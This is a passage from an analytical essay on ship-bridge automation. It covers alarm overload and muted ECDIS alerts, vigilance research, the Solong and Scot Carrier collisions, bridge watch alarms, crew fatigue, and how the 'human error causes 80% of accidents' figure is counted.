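The study relied on interviews and short voyages, which can help explain why officers switch off warnings but are a poor way to learn how many do. None of its 23 findings gives a percentage, so "most operators" is the agency heads' impression. The ships were not a random sample of the world fleet, and officers may behave differently, or speak less freely, with an accident investigator on the bridge. The study does quote a useful 2019 survey by the marine insurer Shipowners' Club, in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them. Among third officers,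 the most junior rank listed, 60% agreed.

### How many alerts, and how many matter

Motz, Hockel and colleagues (2009), in *Development of a Concept for Bridge Alert Management*, counted alerts with pen and paper on the bridges of six ships. More than half of the alerts concerned other ships that might pass too close or that the radar had lost track of. Some of those ships were in harbour, behind land. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), a study for the ship-classification society Lloyd's Register, describes a similar count on two sister passenger ships less than three years old.

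| Alerts per hour on the bridge | Open sea | Coastal waters | Harbour, anchorage or pilotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six ships (Motz and colleagues) | 4.4 | 11.8 | 16.2 |
| New passenger ship on company settings (Schliemann-Haug) | 14.7 | 26.1 | 41.6 |
| Sister ship on its captain's own settings (Schliemann-Haug) | 4.3 | 10.5 | 14.2 |

Schliemann-Haug averages the figures for two sister ships and concludes that alarm rates at sea have risen a great deal in 20 years. The separate figures support a narrower conclusion. The ship whose captain had relaxed the settings had about the same alarm rate as the older ships, while the rate on the ship that followed company policy was roughly three times as high. The ship with more alarms also left through a long, narrow harbour entrance and met slightly more traffic, which may explain part of the difference.

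The highest alert rate came on a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, when the observers counted 163 alerts in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with a peak of 74 an hour. The officers guessed 50 to 70. They were looking out of the window and had given up on the alarms, which a quartermaster went round muting.

Each alert also takes time. In a simulator experiment with experienced officers, *The Impact of Bridge Alerts on Navigating Officers* (2019) found that 16 alerts in a watch led to 22.4 minutes of work, or 1.4 minutes each. At that pace, an hour of alerts at Gibraltar's peak rate would have taken 104 minutes to handle. The officers in the experiment considered 45% of the alerts distracting and given too high a priority.

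Of the 65 bridge and engine-room officers who answered Schliemann-Haug's questionnaire, 54 said that all or most of their alarms were useful. But when they considered ten typical alarms, they said that only 29% required action, such as operating a valve or speaking to someone. They read and quickly forgot another 23%. An alert that a turn is coming, for example, can be useful without indicating danger.

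A rough calculation shows how rarely an alert warns of a danger the officer has not noticed. Suppose a ship in coastal waters gets 10 alerts an hour, or 40 in a four-hour watch. Suppose also that the ship heads for an unnoticed danger once in 1,000 watches, and that the system always gives one alert for it. About one alert in 40,000 would then warn of such a danger. The figure of 1,000 watches is a guess, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

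- Alerts in 1,000 watches: 40 × 1,000 = 40,000
- Alerts that reveal an unnoticed danger: 1
- Time spent on all of them: 40,000 × 1.4 minutes ≈ 930 hours

About once in three years, an officer who stands two watches a day for six months of the year would be heading for a danger that nobody had noticed. Silencing the alerts would save that officer nearly an hour in every watch, and on almost every watch nothing bad would follow, so the decision is reasonable from the officer's point of view. But the officers on 1,000 ships stand 6,000 watches a day. If they all silenced their alerts, about six ships a day would be heading for an unnoticed danger with no alarm to warn them. Most would probably escape anyway, because the officer would look up in time or the ship would pass clear by luck.

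The same reasoning applies to checking the ship's position. Officers told MAIB and DMAIB that fixes by other means hardly ever disagreed with the satellite position, so some saw the checks as counterproductive. The *Royal Majesty* and the recent spread of jamming show why the checks are needed, but an officer who has never seen a false position sees no benefit from making them.

The investigators found it "difficult to understand" why crews also disabled alerts in open and coastal waters, where alerts are much rarer than in harbour approaches and a lone officer at night needs them more. This probably happened because people rarely change settings. On three of the six ships in Motz's study, nobody adjusted an alarm limit during the voyage. If officers choose settings to suit the noisiest hour of a voyage, the alerts stay silent for the rest of it. The *Royal Majesty*'s depth alarm stayed silent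 for the same reason.

MAIB and DMAIB also listed 15 groundings from 2008 to 2017 in which the way crews set up or used ECDIS played a part. In eight of them the audible alarm was off, faulty or otherwise silent. On the container ship *Umm Salal*, the crew had switched it off to stop it sounding continuously. Eight out of 15 does not prove that muting causes groundings. If most ships mute or ignore their alarms, as the agency heads believed, one would expect about half even if muting made no difference. The *Dart* is better evidence. Its officer fell asleep, the ship left its planned route, and the audible alarm, which might have woken him, was not working.

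### More training, better design or fewer alerts?

Ship operators told investigators that their main worry was whether officers could use ECDIS competently. The standard course lasts about 40 hours, and many officers could not remember when they had taken it or what it covered. Most of the officers who stood out as experts worked for cruise and tanker companies that trained them thoroughly, sometimes in company simulators.

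The case for training has grown stronger since then. The UK Hydrographic Office (2026), which publishes Admiralty charts, warns that wrong depth settings can make alarms sound too often or not at all. Infomarine's *ECDIS knowledge gaps exposed*, a summary of 5,000 assessments of bridge teams, reports that some officers believed GPS to be 100% accurate. The quieter of the two sister ships also suggests that an experienced captain can reduce alarms by adjusting the settings.

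In *From Paper to Digital* (2025), Hasanspahić, Brčić and colleagues analysed questionnaire answers from 154 active seafarers, most of them masters or senior officers. They recruited people through agencies, LinkedIn and respondents' own contacts, so the sample probably favours people interested in the subject. The typical respondent strongly agreed that they knew ECDIS well enough to use it "proficiently and flawlessly", and also strongly agreed that more training would help.

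Yet 93% said their company had a procedure for the safety contour, and they then described many different ways of working it out, some of which the researchers thought might be unsafe. MAIB and DMAIB had found the same mix of confidence and patchy knowledge when they asked officers in person to explain the settings. Officers' self-ratings are therefore a poor guide to who needs training.

Users told MAIB and DMAIB that serious malfunctions were rare, but system crashes topped the list of problems in the other study's questionnaire. Both findings can be true, because people asked about their most frequent problem will name one even if no problem is frequent.

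Training cannot prevent alerts that sound whatever the officer does. MAIB and DMAIB saw such alerts with certain isolated dangers on the chart. Schliemann-Haug prints a letter from the captain of one of the ten largest cruise ships in the world, who had done everything possible to reduce the alarms. During arrivals, the alarm for leaving the route corridor still sounded every 10 or 15 seconds. It came from 12 unsynchronised displays at more than 85 decibels, on a bridge where the background noise was below 60. The helmsman could not always hear the steering orders. Widening the corridor would have stopped the alarm, but the corridor would then have included real dangers.

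The equipment also varies so much that training on one model only partly carries over to the next. Makers choose their own menus, terms and alarm behaviour, and the ferry officer's search for the "guard zone" is an example of the difficulty this can cause on watch. In 2019 the IMO issued guidelines for standard terms, symbols and grouping of information. *Logical grouping of data and control functions on the displays* arranges 48 types of navigation information into 13 groups, based on card sorting by 63 seafarers and a check by another 35.

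The benefit of a standard layout is uncertain. Few officers told MAIB and DMAIB that they had trouble switching between models, though the investigators suspected that few officers switched often. A standard layout would help an officer find the contour setting but would not stop an alarm from sounding every ten seconds.

MAIB and DMAIB put more of the blame on design than on officers. They concluded that designers had automated many of the warnings because it was technically possible, without testing the results on different ships and in different waters. They also thought IMO's committees were too slow and bureaucratic to act on what users reported.

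In *Usability in Ship Bridge Design*, Danielsen and Petersen note that researchers have complained about bridge equipment for decades with little result. They interviewed seafarers and other parties to learn who had the influence, interest and responsibility to change it. This approach is sensible because the officers who work with the alarms seldom choose the equipment.

In the questionnaire, 70% of respondents wanted only certain members of the bridge team to be able to change the safety contour. Such a lock would stop a careless officer from entering a bad value. But MAIB and DMAIB found that officers changed the settings too seldom, so a lock might keep a value meant for the open sea in place all the way up a river. The better lock is probably the kind MAIB found on some models after the *Muros* grounding, which blocks only dangerous combinations of settings.

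The evidence so far suggests that improving the alerts should come before retraining officers. In the calculation above, even a perfectly trained officer receives 40,000 alerts for one unnoticed danger. Cutting the alerts by nine-tenths would still leave only one such danger per 4,000 alerts, too few for anyone to stay attentive. Giving the grounding alarm its own sound and keeping it rare would help more. If it sounded in only one watch out of ten, about one alarm in 100 would be correct, which might well be often enough for officers to respond.

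Seafarers are not against alarms in principle. Most respondents to the questionnaire had seen a helmsman receive a wrong order or carry out an order wrongly, and 56% wanted a new alarm to catch such errors.

### What the new rules change

IMO adopted a standard for bridge alert management in 2010 to address alarm overload. Motz and colleagues describe how the scheme, which IMO first applied to integrated navigation systems, sorts alerts by urgency. An alarm requires the crew to act at once and sounds until someone acknowledges it. A warning sounds briefly and flags a condition that may become dangerous. A caution appears on the screen without a sound.

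In principle, this makes the grounding alarm as distinct as it needs to be. But the two new passenger ships complied with the standard and still produced the rates in the table. None of the officers interviewed for Schliemann-Haug's report distinguished alarms from warnings, even after the terms were explained; they considered anything that beeped and flashed an alarm. Schliemann-Haug suggests that the rules fail partly because they set no measurable limit on the number of alerts. The process industries have a benchmark of about 12 alarms an hour for one operator, although it does not apply directly to a ship's bridge.

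Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (January 2026) draws on more than 40 million alarm events from 11 ships. Fewer than half of the ships kept below 30 alarms an hour, according to MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea*. Crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassed the circuits, as bridge officers did with ECDIS in 2018. Lloyd's Register thinks modest engineering changes can bring real improvement, and a pilot project on a working cruise ship reduced the alarms.

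The charts themselves are also changing. S-100 is a new family of data standards from the International Hydrographic Organization, which coordinates the national chart-making offices. It includes a format for electronic charts and another, S-102, for detailed depth grids. With a depth grid, ECDIS could draw the safety contour at the depth the ship needs, instead of moving to the next deeper line on the chart. The alarm would then no longer sound at the mouths of channels that are deep enough, and officers would have less reason to lower the setting or turn the alarm off. A related format carries water levels, which could supply the live tide data that planners asked for.

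S-100 will not reduce the alerts about other ships, which made up half of those that Motz and colleagues counted. Its finer depth grids also cannot show reefs that nobody has surveyed, and MAIB and DMAIB expected poor depth data to persist for many years in some parts of the world.

IMO adopted a revised ECDIS standard for S-100 in 2022. Owners have been able to install equipment that meets it since 1 January 2026, and all ECDIS newly installed from 1 January 2029 must meet it. Ships may keep older equipment they already have, so an owner who installs a conventional ECDIS in 2028 can go on using it, with the chart maker's contours, until it needs replacing.

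## Keeping a lookout on a ship that steers itself

Chart alarms matter most when the officer of the watch is not looking, and an autopilot makes it easier not to look because the ship holds its heading either way. On a ship steered by hand, somebody stands at the wheel and faces forward day and night. An autopilot frees that person for other work, and the officer who stays on the bridge may have nothing to do for an hour or more except look out of the window and check the radar and the chart.

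### Why monitoring is hard

During the Second World War the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators on submarine patrol could search before they began to miss things. To find out, the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), in which people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face one step a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the person watching had to press a key. Over the two-hour test, people missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

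Mackworth also found that people kept up their performance if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or if he told them after each signal whether they had caught it. Bridge officers get no feedback on what they miss unless the ship hits it, and they usually stand watch without such breaks for four hours, or six on ships with only two watchkeepers.

Mackworth's clock test is only a rough model of a ship's watch, though. *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention* (Parasuraman, 1979) found that people became worse at telling signals from non-signals only when events came quickly and they had to compare each one with something in memory. Little happens quickly on an empty sea, so an officer who keeps looking will probably spot a ship about as well in the third hour as in the first. The larger risk is that the officer stops looking,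 and an officer with a tablet computer has more distractions than Mackworth's volunteers, who were alone in a room with the clock.

Lisanne Bainbridge, also a psychologist, worked out the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, but her argument fits a ship's bridge closely:

1. Designers think of the operator as unreliable, so they try to give the work to a machine.
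2. Designers make errors too, and these become faults in the machine.
3. Designers cannot automate everything. They leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, plus the job of monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.
4. People cannot watch a display on which almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is not working.
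5. Taking over requires skill and an up-to-date picture of what is going on. Skills fade without use, and the picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that plant operators came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process.
6. The most reliable machines therefore need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge also doubted a common remedy, making operators write down readings at intervals. People can copy numbers without noticing what they are, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did with their hourly positions. Her paper explains why automation may add to the human operator's problems, but because it is an argument rather than a measurement, it cannot show whether automation prevents more accidents than those problems cause.

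### The *Solong* and the anchored tanker

The container ship *Solong* left Grangemouth for Rotterdam on the evening of 9 March 2025 with 14 people aboard. According to MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2025), it passed the Longstone lighthouse, off north-east England, at about 01:30 and settled on a heading of 150°. Apart from a slight deviation at 03:45, it held that heading for the next eight hours. The master, Vladimir Motin, had gone to bed shortly before 23:00. He returned at 07:00 and stood the watch alone.

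At 09:47 the *Solong*, still on 150° at about 16 knots, hit the American tanker *Stena Immaculate*, which was anchored off the Humber with about 220,000 barrels of aviation fuel. The fuel caught fire. Mark Pernia, an able seaman at the *Solong*'s bow, died, and the other 36 people on the two ships escaped.

Neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge. Visibility in the area was reportedly patchy, between a quarter of a mile and 2 miles. At 16 knots a ship covers 2 miles in seven and a half minutes and a quarter of a mile in less than one, so eyesight alone might have given the master very little warning. The *Solong*'s radar, however, picked up the tanker about 37 minutes before the collision, when it was some 10 miles away.

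As of early December 2026, MAIB does not appear to have published its final report. The fullest public account of what happened on the bridge therefore comes from the criminal court in London, where a jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter on 2 February 2026.

### How a judge tested a claim of mode confusion

Motin argued in his defence that he had kept a proper lookout and then become confused about the steering. He said he identified the risk of collision at 8 miles, watched the tanker by eye from about 3 miles, and decided to turn at 1 mile. He then tried to switch from autopilot to manual steering, pressed the wrong button, and got no response from the rudder. He said that when he looked at the buttons, he mistook a robot-head sticker, which marked the autopilot, for a smiley face that meant manual steering. He then focused on a fault he had heard about from another ship.

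The jury could find gross negligence whether or not this was true, so the verdict did not settle the question, and the judge had to decide it to pass sentence. Baker (2026), in *R v Vladimir Motin*, rejected the account and found it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout from about 09:00 and did not know the tanker was there until impact or just before. Some of his reasons are stronger than others.

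| Evidence | What the judge found | How much it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The steering buttons | Top for autopilot, bottom for manual, so pressing the wrong one was not plausible | Little |
| The stickers | Motin had understood them since April 2024 and had sailed with them for more than six months | Some |
| The last half-mile | He kept going at full speed, although he believed he had room to stop, and sounded no alarm | Some |
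| The minute after impact | He did nothing except pull back the throttle when he heard the engine overload | More |
| What he told others | He did not mention lost steering to any of his crew after abandoning ship | Most |

The arguments from plausibility are the weakest. Experienced people do press wrong buttons. The voyage recorder of the *Manawanui* shows that its officers were confused, but a judge who thought no trained officer would drive a ship at full power towards danger would have disbelieved them. Baker accepted that errors with familiar equipment can disorient people, and noted that the expert witnesses were master mariners with no specific expertise in behavioural science.

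Motin's behaviour afterwards is harder to explain away. The officers of the *Manawanui* complained of lost steering within about a minute and tried every remedy they could think of, but missed the right one. If Motin had believed that his steering had failed, he would have had every reason to tell his chief engineer once they were off the ship. Instead, the account he gave the engineer suggested that he had noticed the tanker only at the last moment. Witnesses on the tanker had wondered at the time whether anybody was on the *Solong*'s bridge.

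Motin's claim to have watched the tanker by eye from 3 miles is also hard to reconcile with the reported visibility of 2 miles or less, although the ruling does not rely on this.

Baker rejected Motin's story, which he thought described worse conduct than a neglected lookout. If it were true, a master who knew he was about to hit a tanker had sailed on without stopping the engine or warning his crew. Baker found that sounding the general alarm would surely have saved Pernia. He sentenced Motin to six years on the less serious basis that he had neglected his lookout.

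Judged by the master's account alone, the *Solong* would have been counted as a case of mode confusion. Accident researchers who rely on officers' accounts risk the same error, because a confusing machine is a more sympathetic explanation than an officer who was not looking. The opposite error is also possible, as when crews report a breakdown although nothing has broken.

Officers neglected the lookout long before there were autopilots, but the autopilot helps to explain how the neglect on the *Solong* could last for 47 minutes, since a helmsman would have been facing the tanker. The chief engineer and the cook visited the bridge during that time and stayed for 20 to 30 minutes. Baker thought that Motin had neglected the lookout both during and after their visit, so having other people on the bridge evidently does not replace having someone assigned to keep a lookout.

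### A turn at a planned waypoint

The second officer of the British cargo ship *Scot Carrier* was awake when it hit the Danish barge *Karin Høj* in the Baltic, off southern Sweden, at 03:27 on 13 December 2021. The ship was carrying timber from Latvia to Scotland. The barge capsized, possibly in less than 20 seconds, and both men aboard died. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the collision* (2023) draws on the ship's voyage recorder, which captured in detail what the second officer did that night.

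He had drunk several beers, slept for about two hours and taken over the watch at 23:13. From shortly before 02:00 he was talking to strangers on a video chat site on his tablet. He switched on the bridge lights to show one of them his surroundings, and then the searchlight to show the deck. The *Karin Høj* was ahead in the same traffic lane at about half his speed. At 03:03, when it was 2.2 miles ahead, his ship's AIS registered it as a dangerous target. On their current courses the two vessels would pass 0.88 of a mile apart.

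At 03:21 the second officer told his chat partner that he had to alter course. He set the autopilot to 270° for the next leg of the planned route without first checking for traffic. The turn pointed the ship at the barge, which was 0.82 miles away. MAIB estimated that this left little more than three minutes to avoid a collision. He saw a light 50 seconds before impact, when the barge was about 225 metres away and the ship needed 600 metres to stop.

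Whoever planned the route before departure could not have known that a barge would be there. The officer had to decide whether it was safe to turn where the plan specified. MAIB observed that with modern equipment he "had little to do other than keep lookout" and follow the ship's progress along the route. He did not have to steer during the 79 minutes between the course changes at 02:02 and 03:21. The ship's navigating officers had routinely disabled the radar, AIS and chart look-ahead alarms because they went off so often.

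Nobody knows what the mate of the *Karin Høj*, who was presumably on watch, saw or did. The position of the barge's thrusters suggested that it was still on autopilot when it capsized, but the capsize may have moved them. If he turned the controls to get out of the way, they would have had no effect unless he disengaged the autopilot first.

The second officer returned to his original course and speed without telling anyone. Coastguards noticed the barge's emergency beacon and questioned him by radio, and the master learned of the collision 17 minutes after it happened. A Danish court later convicted the second officer of manslaughter and maritime drunkenness and sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

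### An alarm to check that somebody is awake

The bridge watch alarm is meant to address a weakness in watchkeeping that automation exposed. IMO's 2002 standard for the device included a setting that switched the alarm on whenever the autopilot was on. IMO later advised against that setting because the rules now require the alarm to run throughout the voyage.

The officer had to press a button on the *Karin Høj*'s watch alarm within a set interval of between 3 and 12 minutes. If the officer didn't, a light came on for 15 seconds, and then a buzzer sounded on the bridge for another 15. If there was still no response, an alarm sounded in the master's cabin for one to three minutes, followed by the general alarm to wake everyone.

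A shorter interval between button presses alerts the master sooner but interrupts the officer more often. If an officer falls asleep just after pressing the button on a ship making 12 knots, the ship travels two and a half miles before the alarm reaches the master's cabin with a 12-minute interval, and 0.7 of a mile with a 3-minute interval. But the 3-minute interval requires the officer to press the button 80 times in a four-hour watch instead of 20. Officers stay awake on almost every watch anyway, so it is understandable that some turn the alarm off.

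MAIB has found the watch alarm switched off or not working on several ships. The master of the cargo ship *Ruyter* left the bridge unattended in October 2017, and the ship ran onto Rathlin Island, off Northern Ireland. MAIB found that the crew routinely left the alarm off, and that this had become normal because nothing bad had followed. On the *Lysblink Seaways*, which grounded in western Scotland in 2015, a separate alarm on the radar sounded every six minutes, but the officer could reset it from his chair. On the *BBC Marmara*, where the watchkeeper had been drinking and fell asleep, MAIB listed the alarm among the safeguards that the crew had removed. The skipper of the prawn trawler *Crystal Stream* fell asleep alone on watch in June 2025, and MAIB's *Safety flyer to the fishing industry* reports that the boat's watch alarm was not operating and was not connected to the autopilot.

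| Vessel | What the watchkeeper was doing | Would a working alarm have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| *Ruyter*, 2017 | Away from the bridge | Very likely, by alerting the chief officer |
| *Crystal Stream*, 2025 | Asleep | Probably |
| *BBC Marmara*, 2021 | Asleep | Probably |
| *Lysblink Seaways*, 2015 | Inattentive after drinking | Doubtful, since he kept resetting the radar's alarm |
| *Scot Carrier*, 2021 | Chatting online | Unlikely |
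| *Solong*, 2025 | Probably not looking | Unknown |

The alarm detects whether somebody is there to press a button, not whether they are looking at the sea. MAIB therefore listed the silent alarm on the *Scot Carrier* among the issues that had not directly contributed to the collision. The *Solong* case is less clear. Baker found that Motin routinely sailed without the alarm, in knowing breach of the Safety of Life at Sea convention, and called him "a serious accident waiting to happen". But he did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision, and said it would be speculative to suggest it. The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years* (2026) describes a system that needed a response every 30 minutes, far longer than the usual maximum of 12. At 12 minutes, it would have required at least three responses between 09:00 and the collision. Each would have interrupted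 whatever Motin was doing, and might or might not have made him look up.

MAIB says it has often found the alarm inactive when a watchkeeper had fallen asleep after drinking. We would expect this if the alarm works, because an officer it wakes in time does not run aground. But as with the muted chart alarms, it could also just mean that most crews leave the alarm off.

### Fatigue, drink and missing lookouts

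Alcohol played a part in four of the six cases in the table, and fatigue explains several others better than theories about monitoring do. MAIB thought it highly likely that the *Crystal Stream*'s skipper was severely fatigued from working in the days before the accident. MAIB's *Grounding and subsequent loss of the prawn trawler Sustain* (2025) found that normal fishing routines had built up a large sleep debt before the skipper fell asleep in November 2023. In October 2025 the skipper of the *Silver Cloud II*, who was ill and had rested less than the law requires, also fell asleep. STV News' *Unwell skipper fell asleep at helm of fishing boat which ran aground* reports MAIB's finding that the boat's watch alarm gave no effective protection. An autopilot can keep a boat moving in a straight line while the skipper sleeps, though it does not cause the fatigue.

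The rules on working hours allow schedules that can leave officers very tired. A country may set either a maximum of 72 hours of work a week or a minimum of 77 hours of rest, which permits 91 hours of work. Two officers who alternate six-hour watches each work 84 hours a week before any other duties, which exceeds the 72-hour limit but is allowed under the minimum-rest rule.

Small crews also leave nobody to act as lookout. The *Karin Høj* sailed with only its two officers, though it should also have had at least one seaman. In December that part of the Baltic is dark for about 17 hours a day. Each officer was already on watch for about 12 hours a day, and would have had to work another eight and a half to provide a separate lookout in the dark.

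But a shortage of people does not explain the other two ships. The *Scot Carrier* had a crew of eight against a minimum of six, and the *Solong* had 14 against a minimum of nine. MAIB thought that a seaman on lookout could have prevented the *Scot Carrier*'s collision. The crew considered its seamen more useful on jobs such as deck maintenance, and wrote in the log that a lookout was on the bridge when there was none. Motin is not an obvious case of exhaustion either. He had eight hours between watches, and The Maritime Executive's *UK Report Says Solong Did Not Have Lookouts Despite “Patchy” Visibility* (2025) reports that he slept for up to about seven hours.

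These habits predate compulsory ECDIS and bridge watch alarms. MAIB's 2004 study of bridge watchkeeping covered accidents to merchant ships from 1994 to 2003. A third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night, and two-thirds of the vessels in collisions were not keeping a proper lookout. A third of all the night-time accidents involved a lone watchkeeper, but we can't tell whether having a lone watchkeeper made accidents more likely without knowing how many ships sail with one person on the bridge at night. If half of them do, those ships had proportionally fewer accidents than the others.

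British guidance did not clearly require a separate lookout. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency had variously told masters that they "ought not" to leave an officer as sole lookout in the dark, that doing so was dangerous and irresponsible, and that Britain did not consider it safe. After the *Scot Carrier* collision, MAIB asked the agency to state plainly that a separate lookout was an absolute requirement.

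### "Humans do not make good monitors"

MAIB went further in its annual report for 2024, published in July 2025. All at Sea's *MAIB Publishes Annual Report 2024* prints the statement by Moll, then Chief Inspector. He blamed the *Scot Carrier* collision on poor watchkeeping, but he thought that three others, including the *Solong*'s, showed a need to "radically rethink" what human watchkeepers do on a digital bridge. He wrote that people make poor monitors, find something else to occupy them when they have too little to do, and can be reluctant to use the functions that would warn them of trouble.

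The public evidence on Moll's examples supports him only in part. He wrote before the *Solong* trial, and the judge's finding there puts that collision closer to the *Scot Carrier*'s. MAIB's *Collision between the bulk carrier Polesie and the general cargo ship Verity* examines a collision that killed five people. Its lessons, about acting early, keeping a lookout and the timing of advice from traffic controllers ashore, could all have come from a report written fifty years ago.

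Some readers took the statement as a case for more automation. The law firm Pinsent Masons read it as a question about whether advancing technology would do the watchkeeper's job better. Laursen (2026), in *Tech Talk*, used it to introduce "digital watchkeepers" as a tool for bridge teams. Freight News' *Call for AI solution to prevent vessel collisions* reported calls to make such technology compulsory. It also said that, according to MAIB's preliminary report, a lack of real-time awareness had made the *Solong* accident worse. The interim report contains no such finding, because it sets out facts and leaves the causes to the full investigation.

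The two collisions also show the limits of that argument. The *Solong*'s radar detected the tanker 37 minutes before impact, and the *Scot Carrier*'s AIS flagged the barge 24 minutes before impact. A better sensor would have changed nothing if it still reported to an officer who was not looking, through an alarm the crew had silenced. Technology could have helped by giving a warning the officer could not ignore or by taking avoiding action itself, as machine lookouts on uncrewed vessels are supposed to do.

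Other readers took the statement as a warning about the work that automation leaves to people. Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025), from a group of seafarers' unions, presented it as saying that traditional watchkeeping no longer suits modern bridges. A contributor to the thread *MAIB Annual Report*, on the forum of the shipping site gCaptain, asked whether the answer was stronger coffee or electric shock collars, and whether Moll was hinting that AI could do better.

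Moll's complaint that people find other things to do suggests giving officers more work that bears on safety. Judging by the *Scot Carrier*, the simplest way is to put a second person on the bridge at night, so that the officer has to talk to someone about the traffic. Bainbridge suggested another way in 1983, which was for operators to take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. On a ship, this might mean steering by hand for twenty minutes in open water or taking a few bearings of passing ships.

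It would also give officers practice they may need in an emergency. In one of Moll's three examples, the cargo ship *Scot Explorer*, which had the same managers as the *Scot Carrier*, collided with the gas carrier *Happy Falcon*. The master tried to turn away, but MAIB's *Collision between general cargo vessel Scot Explorer and gas carrier Happy Falcon* found that he began the turn on autopilot instead of by hand, so the rudder moved less and the ship turned more slowly.

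## What accident statistics say about the net effect

An investigator can show where an error went on one ship, but finding out whether automation reduces accidents overall requires counting accidents across many ships. The figure people usually cite in favor of automation, that human error causes about 80% of accidents at sea, is hard to trace to a source, and it is even harder to say what it measures.

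### Where the 80% came from

Writers tend to cite the figure as common knowledge before starting their main argument. Soma, in *New approach to maritime safety needed*, calls it "well documented" and then argues that shipping should pay more attention to leadership and less to checklists. Supporters of uncrewed ships use the same figure to argue for removing the crew.

In *Searching for the origins of the myth*, Wróbel (2021) tries to trace the source of the share of maritime accidents attributed to human error, which his title calls a myth. One problem he found is that the literature confuses three terms. "Human error" is something a person did wrong. "Human factors" is a field of study, dating from the Second World War, about how people work with equipment. "Human element" is the IMO's term from the 1990s for people's influence on shipping. An accident can easily involve the human element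 without anyone on board having made an error, so a share measured for one term can't be used for another.

The citations for the 80% figure are not much firmer. Some authors trace it to a British research board in 1976 but cite a paper from 1997. Others quote a range of 75% to 96% for accidents that human error caused "at least in part". Omitting that qualifier and choosing a round number near the bottom of the range gives the familiar claim that human error causes 80% of accidents.

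None of this proves that 80% is wrong. The best official figure for Europe comes out remarkably close to it.

### What the official share counts

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) collects accident data from the EU states, Iceland and Norway and publishes a yearly summary, most recently the *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2026* (2026). The previous edition, the *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025), covers 2015 to 2024, explains the coding in detail and gives a human-element share of 78.8%.

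The summary of EMSA's 2025 annual overview presents its human-element figure as the share of investigated casualties that involved the human element. The chapter that derives the figure presents it as a share of contributing factors, the conditions that investigators listed as having helped to cause accidents. The two shares can differ. If one accident has eight contributing factors, all human, and another has two, neither of them human, then 80% of the factors are human but only half of the accidents involve the human element. IIMS's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025 report published by EMSA* has already repeated the summary's version to marine surveyors, and the older figure probably spread the same way.

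EMSA codes each casualty, such as a grounding, by the one or more "accident events" that led to it. Each event is classed as a human action, an equipment failure, the act of another vessel, a hazardous material or unknown. The investigator then picks the factors that contributed to each event from a list of 185. EMSA counts a factor as human if it contributed to a human action, or if it belongs to a group called "human behaviour", whatever type of event it contributed to. Multiplying EMSA's percentages together gives a breakdown of the 78.8%.

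| Contributing factor | Share of all factors |
|---|---|
| Human behaviour, behind a human action | 35.2% |
| Weather, stress, working conditions and similar, behind a human action | 17.4% |
| Rules, procedures and training, behind a human action | 7.1% |
| Tools and equipment, behind a human action | 4.8% |
| Human behaviour, behind an equipment failure or other event | 14.3% |
| **Total "human element"** | **78.8%** |

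If an officer misjudges a turn because of a badly designed tool, the tool counts as part of the human element. The "human behaviour" group includes ship design and the purchase of systems by managers ashore, as well as crew teamwork and maintenance. A pump that fails because its designer chose the wrong seal therefore adds to the human share.

Coding accidents this way is defensible, since designers are people, but it makes the figure useless as an argument for automation. The mismatch between the receiver and the autopilot on the *Royal Majesty* was a design fault, and this scheme could count it as human behaviour. A fleet with nobody on board could still record a human element near 80%, because the scheme would count errors made in design offices and control rooms.

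For measuring only how often someone's action led to an accident, EMSA's more useful figure is 57.7%, the share of accident events that were human actions. Equipment failures made up 25.9%.

### Where the investigator stops asking why

Even that lower number depends on how far back investigators trace the causes of an accident. In a hypothetical case, a ferry hits a quay because a blocked fuel filter stopped its engine. An engineer had not changed the filter because the owner had cut the engine crew from three to two without shortening the list of jobs, and the crewing rules allowed the cut. An investigator could accurately attribute the accident to mechanical failure, human error, bad management or weak regulation, depending on where they stopped.

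The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen wrote in 1990 that analysts stop tracing causes when the evidence runs out, when they reach something familiar enough to accept as an explanation, or when they reach something they know how to fix. An officer's lapse tends to meet all three conditions early. The officer is available for interview, everybody has had lapses, and more training is always a possible remedy.

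Of the 2,426 safety recommendations and actions EMSA counted, 43.6% concerned procedures on ships, 22.7% concerned human factors, most often training and experience, and only 14.7% concerned the ship's structure and equipment. Equipment may be a small part of the problem, but these shares may also depend on what investigators examine. The crews of the *Manawanui* and the *John S. McCain* both lost track of what was steering the ship. The New Zealand court that examined the *Manawanui* asked little about how the controls behaved, while the American investigators of the *John S. McCain* criticised the touchscreens. A statistician working from the two reports would code the accidents differently.

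The shares also come from a small sample. EU states recorded 26,751 casualties and incidents in the ten years and published 950 investigation reports, fewer than one for every 28. They have opened fewer investigations each year since 2018.

### From causes to accidents prevented

Even if human error were shown to cause exactly 80% of accidents, it would not follow that automation could prevent 80% of them.

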